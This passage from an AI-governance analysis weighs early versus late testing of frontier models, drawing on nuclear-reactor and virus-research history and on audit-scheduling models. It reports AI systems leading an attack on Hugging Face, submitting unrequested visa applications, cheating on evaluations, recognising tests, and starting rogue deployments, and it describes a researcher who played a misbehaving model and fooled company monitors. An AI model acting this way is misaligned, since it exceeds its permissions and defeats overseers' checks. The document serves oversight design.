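If an early snapshot has a bad tendency but cannot reach anything outside the test, a closer look is usually enough, because the developer may be about to correct the tendency. An unexpected fall in pretraining loss is a reason to test sooner and more widely, since nobody can say which abilities it will bring. A high rate of evaluation awareness is a reason to trust clean results less and to ask for access to the model's internals. None of these findings alone shows that the model is dangerous.

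An unclear result can still justify a hold if the developer is about to do something it cannot undo. METR could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was closer to 11 hours or 270 hours. While OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could limit or withdraw access if later tests went badly. If OpenAI had planned to publish the weights, an oversight body would have had reason to insist on a better measurement first.

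The evidence needed to lift a hold depends on what the developer says it has fixed. If a model failed in 21% of runs, 13 clean runs of the repaired version would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. The evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that it had fallen below 0.1%, and would also have to check that the model had not simply learned to recognise the test.

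## Does waiting make a project harder to stop?

An oversight body can usually learn more from tests as a model nears completion, which is a reason to wait. But in the meantime the developer spends more money and makes more plans that depend on the result. If those plans make officials reluctant to act on a bad result, a good late test may improve safety less than a mediocre early one. This growing difficulty of intervening is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma, and regulators of nuclear power and virus research have decades of experience with it.

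### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of companies led by the electricity supplier Detroit Edison applied to build a nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit. The reactor, later named Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, which makes new fuel by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. A few weeks earlier, the core of the government's small experimental breeder had partly melted during a test.

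The companies needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The AEC's outside safety advisers reviewed the plans that June, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). They had no evidence that the reactor would be unsafe, but they had too little information to be confident that it could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that the planned research would settle the question before the companies wanted to start the reactor. One adviser, the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, was fairly optimistic about the known problems but worried more about the unknown ones. He thought a new technology always brings surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail".

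The companies had already chosen 8 August for the groundbreaking ceremony. In late June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he intended to attend, although his agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The AEC's staff agreed with the advisers about the problems but expected research to solve them in time. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, on condition that the companies show the reactor was safe before running it. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant one with such questions unresolved, but he thought that waiting might delay a very important programme.

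Three labour unions challenged the permit, and an appeals court set it aside in 1960. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), holding that the AEC could leave its final safety decision until the companies applied to operate the reactor. The majority reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve some problems while building the plant. The companies were building at their own risk, and the AEC had no authority to consider their investment when deciding on the operating licence.

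Justice William Douglas, dissenting, doubted that officials could in practice ignore the money already spent. Once the companies had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive project that turns out to be useless.

The reactor started at low power in 1963, and the AEC licensed it for high power in December 1965. In October 1966, while the operators were raising the power, loose metal blocked the flow of sodium and two fuel assemblies began to melt. The operators shut the reactor down after radiation alarms sounded. *Fermi*, a history of the site by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, reports no abnormal release of radiation. The reactor did not restart for almost four years.

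Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, traces the accident to a part that was supposed to make the reactor safer. Late in the design, engineers had added metal guides to spread out the molten fuel if the core melted, and covered them with sheets of zirconium. Two of the sheets came loose. Workers had noticed unusually high temperatures in June and August but suspected faulty instruments.

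The accident is weak evidence for Douglas's view, because no reviewer in 1956 could have examined the zirconium sheets, which the engineers did not add until 1959. It fits Brooks's warning about trivial details much better. It also supports the AEC's policy of raising the power in steps, since the reactor had reached only about 15% power when the alarms sounded. It does not explain why the AEC granted the operating licence. The money already spent may have been the reason, or officials may have thought the reactor was safe.

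The events of 1956 are better evidence of momentum. The AEC's chairman had accepted an invitation to the ceremony before the companies had built anything, so even a review at the start of construction came late enough for officials to feel some pressure. Sixteen years later, the AEC did refuse to extend the reactor's licence, and the companies closed the reactor after spending more than $130 million. But by then its fuel was nearly used up, so there was less to lose by closing it.

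### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, is a counterexample to Douglas's warning. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, announced the project in 1965 at an estimated cost of $65 million to $75 million. By the time the company finished building it in the mid-1980s, the cost had grown to billions. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* recounts that the plant ran at 5% of full power for tests but never operated commercially.

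After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the NRC required plant owners to plan evacuations with state and local governments. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not safely evacuate residents around the Shoreham plant, and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, took its side. The NRC would not license the plant without their approval, but it later dropped the rule that state and local governments had to take part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. In April 1989 it voted 4 to 0 for a full-power licence, but the state still closed the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported that, by the time of the vote, the plant's owner had a deal to sell the $5.5 billion plant to the state for $1 in return for a decade of higher electricity rates.

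Shoreham shows that people can stop even a finished project. The county and the state stopped the plant, while the federal regulator, the NRC, did roughly what Douglas would have predicted and changed a rule that stood in the plant's way. The NRC had a reasonable argument for the change, since any county could otherwise have vetoed a plant by refusing to plan for emergencies. The county and state officials had not approved the construction, so they had no earlier decision of their own to defend. An oversight body could copy this arrangement by having different people make the early and late decisions about an AI project.

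Waiting was also extremely expensive. Long Island was as hard to evacuate in 1973 as in 1983, and reviewers could have noticed this before construction, but the rule that made evacuation decisive came only after Three Mile Island. The low-power tests also raised the cost of dismantling the reactor, to about $186 million in total, because they made it radioactive.

### Reviewing a programme still in research

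By the early 1970s the AEC wanted to build breeder reactors across the country. It was spending more than $100 million a year on the programme and predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much generating capacity as the whole country had in the early 1970s. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action. The AEC wrote these statements for individual plants but argued that one for the whole programme would be guesswork, because the programme was still in research.

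The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued and won. *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) noted that earlier cases had mostly concerned single projects, while this one extended the law to the earliest phases of developing a programme.

Judge Wright (1973), who wrote the decision in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, explained why it is difficult to decide when an agency should write an environmental impact statement. At the start of research, the statement would be guesswork. After the technology had proved itself, the statement could be thorough and accurate, but it would be of little use because the agency would already have spent the money and closed off the alternatives. Wright named four factors for choosing a time between these two points, and they apply naturally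 to a large AI training run.

| Factor | Breeder programme in 1973 | Frontier training run about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of commercial success, and how soon | High, with a demonstration plant due by 1980 | High, often within a year |
| Information about effects and alternatives | Forecasts of waste and reactor numbers to 2000 | Tests of earlier models and forecasts from small runs, but little about new abilities |
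| Commitments that nobody can reverse | Over $100 million a year, which slowed work on other designs | Money spent on chips and staff, and soon a set of weights that someone could steal |
| Severity of the effects | Large amounts of waste, hazardous for centuries | Disputed, but possibly catastrophic |

For a frontier run, the first, third and fourth factors favour an early review. The second is harder to judge, since even a good forecast of a model's loss gives little information about what the model will be able to do. Wright answered a similar objection by pointing out that the AEC had used forecasts reaching beyond 2000 to persuade Congress to fund the programme, so it could hardly call environmental forecasts for the same period impossible. Likewise, a developer that can tell investors what its next model will do can also tell an oversight body, though it may have forecast how well the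 model will write code without considering how well it will break into computers. Wright wanted the AEC to say plainly what it did not know and amend the statement as it learned more, and a developer could do the same.

The court also wanted agencies to check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement was due, and to give reasons if they thought it was not. Yearly checks would be too infrequent for frontier AI, but a duty to give reasons would stop a developer from saying "too early" about every version until the model was on sale.

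The court required the AEC to write an environmental impact statement, but it did not stop the programme or question whether it was wise. The law binds federal agencies, so it would not apply to a private company's training run merely because the run was dangerous. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that judges could not use a balancing test of this kind to demand a statement before an agency had made a formal proposal. Wright's factors are therefore more useful for writing a new law than for suing under the existing one. Congress stopped funding the breeder programme's demonstration plant in 1983, mainly because of rising costs, after the government had spent more than $1 billion.

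### From journals to grants

American officials first tried to control risky virus research when scientists were about to publish it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US government had helped fund both projects. When the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the government's biosecurity advisers recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the work.

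By then the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and the journals had sent the papers to reviewers. The government also had no good way to share the missing details with health officials while keeping them from everyone else. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the advisers looked at revised versions of the papers and changed their minds, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The advisers may have been right that the benefits for tracking dangerous strains outweighed the risk. But they were deciding only what the journals should print, and it was too late to consider whether anyone should make the viruses or how secure the laboratory needed to be.

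The government then moved its checks closer to the start of research. A policy of March 2012 told agencies to look for dangerous experiments among the projects they funded, and from 2013 the health department reviewed certain H5N1 proposals before paying for them. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later decided that 10 of them should continue and exempted them. At the end of 2017 the government replaced the pause with reviews of individual proposals. Those reviews covered only a few projects, partly because the agency paying for the research decided which ones to refer.

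A broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, would have required funders and research institutions to assess risky work before it started and while it continued. On 5 May, President Trump signed the executive order on which US policy now rests. It ended federal funding in China, Iran and certain other countries for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. It also suspended funding for such research elsewhere until officials had written a replacement policy. Officials missed their 120-day deadline for writing it. In less than 14 years, the government went from disputing the wording of two finished papers to withholding money from a whole class of experiments.

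Funding is a convenient point for a review because the researchers need the money and nobody has made anything dangerous yet. But a review at that point does little about privately funded research, and the 2025 order only directed officials to propose a strategy for that. Frontier AI developers rely mostly on private money, so the closest equivalent for them is a review before they get access to very large amounts of computing power.

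### What a late stop can still achieve

A developer can rationally become more reluctant to stop a training run as it nears completion. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for 100 days, which costs $480 million, and the developer expects the finished model to earn $600 million. On the first day, it expects to gain $120 million by going ahead. With ten days left, it has only $48 million left to spend, so it expects to gain $552 million by finishing. A safety concern that the developer values at $200 million would persuade it to cancel the run on the first day but not on the ninetieth. An oversight body can follow the Supreme Court's rule and ignore the $432 million already spent, but the developer will still resist much more strongly than it would have on the first day.

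The comparison with a power plant exaggerates the problem in one respect, because an AI developer can move its chips to another training run the same day, while the owners of Shoreham could not use their reactor for anything else. Late stops also happen. OpenAI withdrew its prototype after the attack on Hugging Face, and the American government forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline when customers were already using them. Momentum probably matters more for a company's whole series of models than for any one of them, because data centre contracts and promises to investors depend on there being a next model.

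Money makes people less willing to stop a project, and the risk of theft, which METR has pointed out, makes stopping less effective. At a 1% chance of theft each month, a halted model has about an 11% chance of being stolen within a year. An order to stop should therefore specify whether the developer must delete the weights or keep them offline under tighter security. Deletion is safer, but investigators could no longer query the model, a problem METR already had with OpenAI's prototype.

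An order to stop comes too late once the developer has published the weights, even if the developer is willing to cooperate. Closing a reactor, by contrast, at least prevents further accidents in its core.

### An early test or a late one

A simple model shows how serious these problems must be before an oversight body should test earlier, when tests are less accurate. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the developer releases it, a dangerous project does 1,000 units of harm and a safe one brings 100 units of benefit. The oversight body can test the project once, and it stops the project if it fails.

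| | Early test | Late test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects caught | 60% | 90% |
| Safe projects wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of stopping | 10 | 60 |

If the body does not stop a dangerous project early, the project also causes some harm, *h*, before release, for instance through theft or an accident in testing.

With the early test, 72% of all projects are safe and pass, 4% are dangerous and pass, and the body stops the other 24%. The expected value is

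0.72 × 100 − 0.04 × (1,000 + *h*) − 0.24 × 10 = 29.6 − 0.04*h*.

With the late test, 85.5% are safe and pass, 1% are dangerous and pass, and the body stops 13.5%. Every dangerous project has already done its early harm, so the expected value is

0.855 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.135 × 60 − 0.1*h* = 67.4 − 0.1*h*.

Either test is far better than no test, which would be worth −10 − 0.1*h*. The late test is better than the early one until *h* exceeds 630, nearly two-thirds of the harm the project would do after release. The greater loss from stopping late matters little because the body stops few projects. If there were no harm before release, the loss from a late stop would have to reach 340, more than three times the benefit of a safe project, for the early test to be better.

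Douglas objected that officials might not act on a late warning at all. If *h* is zero and a late warning leads to a stop with probability *s*, the late test is worth −10 + 77.4*s*, so the early test is better when *s* is below about 51%. If *h* is 300, the early test is better when *s* is below 74%. An oversight body that expects to give in to pressure about half the time should therefore test early, even though the test itself will be worse.

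But this assumes that officials always act on early warnings. The AEC's advisers raised their doubts before construction began, and the AEC granted the permit anyway. If officials act on early warnings with probability *e*, the early test is worth −10 + 39.6*e* when *h* is zero. The early test is then better only if officials are at most about half as likely to act on a late warning as on an early one.

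The model also leaves out using both tests. If the body stops a project that fails either one, and the tests err independently, the expected value is 57.7 − 0.04*h*. This always beats the early test alone, and it beats the late test alone once *h* exceeds about 162. That threshold is so high because of the early test's false alarms. Suppose the body instead responds to an early warning by requiring tighter security and isolation, at a loss of 5, and lets the project continue to the late test. If these restrictions prevent all the early harm from flagged projects, the value is 66.2 − 0.04*h*, and adding the early test is worthwhile once *h* exceeds 20.

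The tests may not be independent, however, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass both. The calculation also treats every stop as permanent, although a developer can often repair a dangerous model, and a safe model that fails a test might be delayed by only a few weeks. It leaves out the cost of the tests, the chance that a competitor will release something worse during the delay, and the extra care developers may take when they know an early test is coming.

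All the figures are invented. For a real project, *h* would be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on thefts and accidents that the developer may not discover for months, and on how much damage the developer's safeguards would prevent.

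## Choosing the dates of audits and evaluations

An oversight body that tests a model both early and late has to decide what triggers each test. Laws and company policies mostly rely on five triggers: a calendar date, an amount of computing power, a measured capability, a change in who uses the model, and an incident. Each leaves a gap that a developer reluctant to be tested could use.

### Five triggers

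| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Work across the whole company, including on models it will never release | Changes between visits | Put off risky work until the auditor has left |
| Training compute | Large runs, before they start | Gains from better methods and tools | Stay just under the limit, or train a small model on a large one's output |
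| Measured capability | Dangerous skills, however the model got them | Skills nobody tests for | Test rarely, or with poor tools |
| Change in internal use or planned release | Growth in the number of people or systems exposed | Accidents in training and testing | Widen access in small steps, or call the work research |
| Incident | Failures that no test predicted | Failures that nobody noticed | Monitor less, or read the definition narrowly |

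Companies that tied their tests to computing power also tied them to progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It also called for one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies evidently expected models to improve in ways that can't be measured by counting operations. In February 2026 Anthropic moved to a calendar schedule and promised a risk report every three to six months.

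A capability trigger comes closest to what people worry about, but it can't work until somebody runs a test, and that test needs its own date. Executive Order 14409 has this problem, since the developer chooses when to submit a model for the NSA's classified tests. The measurement can also fail. If a rule had required an audit at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below the threshold or far above it, depending on how METR counted cheating. Capability is more useful for deciding how strong a measure should be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for those with "Critical" capability.

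The same framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if OpenAI judges them a substantial advance on earlier systems. A law could replace that judgement with a minimum number of users, but only a few of OpenAI's staff had used the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. A rule based on access and safeguards, like the one Kwon and Casper suggest, would have covered that prototype.

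The US government began to use incidents as a trigger in October 2026. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. A new White House task force told companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and that one of them is building an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But companies can only report incidents they have discovered, and OpenAI did not discover one of its June incidents until September.

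Once a company has reported an incident, investigators need time and access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a narrower inquiry to establish the basic facts. Its own investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the prototype. An incident rule should therefore require the developer to preserve the model and the logs under tight security until the inquiry ends.

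### METR's company-wide assessments

METR tested a calendar trigger with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be disclosed, and published a joint report on 19 May.

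METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but that it would not survive a determined effort to shut it down. Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and current models have to reason in writing to do anything this difficult. An evaluator who saw only a finished model could not have learned how the company's monitoring could be defeated or improved.

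METR thinks periodic assessment of a company is much more promising for this kind of risk than testing single models at release. Its own record gives this view some support. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR evaluations of individual models between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026. The company-wide exercise and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview both took place during that gap of more than seven months.

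But the schedule also left a gap. OpenAI's troubles, from the first stray messages in May to the withdrawal of the prototype on 25 July, all fell between METR's first exercise and its second, which ran from August to October 2026. The first report had warned that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, and the attack on Hugging Face came less than eight weeks after METR published it. The warning was sound, but it was too general for anyone at OpenAI to know from it which test to stop.

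The first exercise was also voluntary, which weakens its results. Any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, until the company had approved the use of its private information. Four companies finished, but the public cannot tell whether a fifth started, and a company expecting a bad report would have had the most reason to withdraw. Participants could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly support and did not need for its conclusions. METR is open about all this, and the terms were better than those of some earlier agreements, which had let companies approve its reports before publication. A law that set the date and removed the right to withdraw would correct the worst of these defects.

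METR also reviews companies' own risk reports, which adds another delay. Its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is dated 8 May, between ten and fourteen weeks after the report. By then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely for more than ten weeks. If Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, a review this slow may arrive just as the next report replaces the one it examines. Companies could avoid most of this problem by giving the reviewer a draft, so that both documents could appear on the same day.

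### How far a model can move between audits

If a capability doubles every *D* months, then over an audit interval of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*D*).

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) gives one estimate of *D*. It measures how well a model chooses AI experiments. The model designs experiments for eight open-ended research tasks and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts on each task. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

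If *D* is three months, an auditor who returns after a year will find 16 times the capability. Readers of the audit are further behind because the report takes time to write. METR published its report 64 days, or about 2.1 months, after its first window closed. With that lag, the latest public findings are one audit interval plus 2.1 months old just before a new report comes out.

| Time between audits | Growth by the next audit | Growth by the next published report |
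|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 6.5 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 26 times |

These factors describe one research skill over less than a year, and a model that chooses experiments twice as efficiently is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The result also depends heavily on *D*. If the capability doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold in a year. If it doubled every twelve months, it would grow only twofold, and an annual test might be reasonable. But *D* can change between audits, as the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 shows.

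An oversight body could choose the next date from the results of the last test. Suppose evaluators judge that a skill would become dangerous at *m* times its present level, and that a new assessment takes *L* months. They should begin it no later than

*D* × log₂(*m*) − *L*

months from now. With a doubling time of three months, a fourfold margin and a two-month assessment, that gives four months. If the margin is only 1.5, the model will cross it in about 1.8 months, before a new assessment could finish, so evaluators would have to stay and test continuously. The four-month date would also come too late if *D* turned out to be six weeks, because the model would have crossed the line after three months. Evaluators can guard against this with a short monthly test that only checks whether *D* still holds.

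The formula applies to tests of a model. An audit of records can cover the whole interval if the developer has kept them, so an auditor who arrived in August could still have read OpenAI's alert from 27 June. The visit would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it would have stopped OpenAI from hiding a risky month by scheduling it between visits. Surprise visits would also help, and they are easier to arrange for a review of logs and permissions, which needs a few people for a few days, than for an exercise as large as METR's.

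### Schedules in bills and pledges

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed that every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed auditor every six months, starting a year after the bill became law. At the *TasteVal* rate, capability would grow fourfold between audits. The draft allowed for this by letting the director of the Commerce Department's testing centre order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident, and write rules for continuous oversight. If an auditor decided that new abilities had made an earlier finding invalid, it would have seven days to tell the director, and the developer would have seven more to respond.

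This design used four of the five triggers for audits and the fifth, computing power, to decide which developers were covered. The threshold was 10^26 operations, including any used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid coverage by stopping pretraining just below it. Unlike SB 53, the design counted loss of control as a serious incident even if nobody was hurt. The auditor could see unredacted records and had to report any limits on its access.

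Other parts of the bill were drafted more loosely. It defined a "substantial modification" as a change in how a developer deploys a model, and defined deploying as giving the model to a third party. A developer could therefore have argued that giving its internal agents access to its training systems was not a substantial modification, though the director could still have ordered an audit because the risk had changed. One clause referred to audits every 12 months, while another said twice a year. The testing centre's legal authority would have expired three years after enactment. Audits would have fallen due 12, 18, 24 and 30 months after enactment, with a fifth on the day the authority expired.

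Advocates of AI safety mostly objected that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including Illinois's annual audits. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His objection also applies to audit dates, since a state could not have shortened the six-month interval if it proved too long. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

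The White House has set a date for hiring auditors without legislation, acting through the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which also demanded the incident reports. Stan identifies the task force's chair as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

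The accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September now has deadlines. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The companies have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they must also announce by then how they will introduce the controls, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January.

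The accord covers training, which is an improvement over a review at release. But a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor might spend its first month without agreed standards to audit against, and the board committee could meet in January before the auditor had found anything. The pledges set no interval between audits and are voluntary, though Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The task force could easily improve the accord by asking each company to publish the auditor's name, what the auditor may see and the date of the first report.

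### One model's schedule

The triggers work best in combination, since a developer that avoids one will often set off another. The following schedule covers a large model that a developer expects to release through its own servers. Adopting it in the United States would require a new law, because no oversight body there has all the powers it calls for.

| Stage | Trigger | Who acts | With what power |
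|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Developer reserves chips for a run above 10^26 operations | Developer notifies the testing centre 30 days before training | Centre can demand forecasts, a safety case and security plans, but cannot refuse the run |
| Training | Agreed snapshots, or a loss well below the forecast | Government evaluators on the developer's premises | Test snapshots and require tighter security |
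| Hazardous tests | Developer plans to test hacking with safeguards off | Auditor checks isolation and monitoring | Postpone the test until both work |
| Internal use | Developer plans wide use, or access to sensitive systems | Evaluators get 14 days with the model | Hold that use, with written reasons |
| Release | Evaluators receive working access to the release version | Separate government team gets 30 days | Block release, subject to appeal in court |
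| Update | New tools, or a marked change since the last version assessed | Evaluators decide which tests to repeat | Order a return to the earlier version |
| Every stage | Every three months, plus surprise visits | Licensed auditor | See unredacted records and interview staff |
| Every stage | Incident on a published list, such as a model escaping isolation | Developer reports within 24 hours | Centre can halt the activity and order the developer to preserve evidence |

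The measures become stronger as the evidence improves and more people are exposed. Once training starts, the centre can halt a dangerous activity without stopping the whole project. A separate team handles release so that it has no earlier decision of its own to defend.

The waiting periods need not add much delay. If evaluators had received Mythos Preview on 10 February, two weeks before Anthropic opened it to staff, internal use could have begun as planned. The 30-day release review could then have fitted into the six weeks before the announcement, provided the release version was ready in time. The snapshot tests would take place during training.

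The testing centre (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News) would need more independence from the White House than it has. Without it, companies that suspect political motives will fight every hold, while those with allies in government may never face one. If the centre had to give written reasons for its holds and companies could appeal, courts could review its decisions. The quarterly auditor should be able to publish its main findings without the centre's permission, and could use the summaries that SB 53 already requires as a starting point.

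If the developer plans to publish the weights instead, an order to return to an earlier version would be useless. The 30-day review should then end in a decision that the developer must wait for, even if the evaluators are late.
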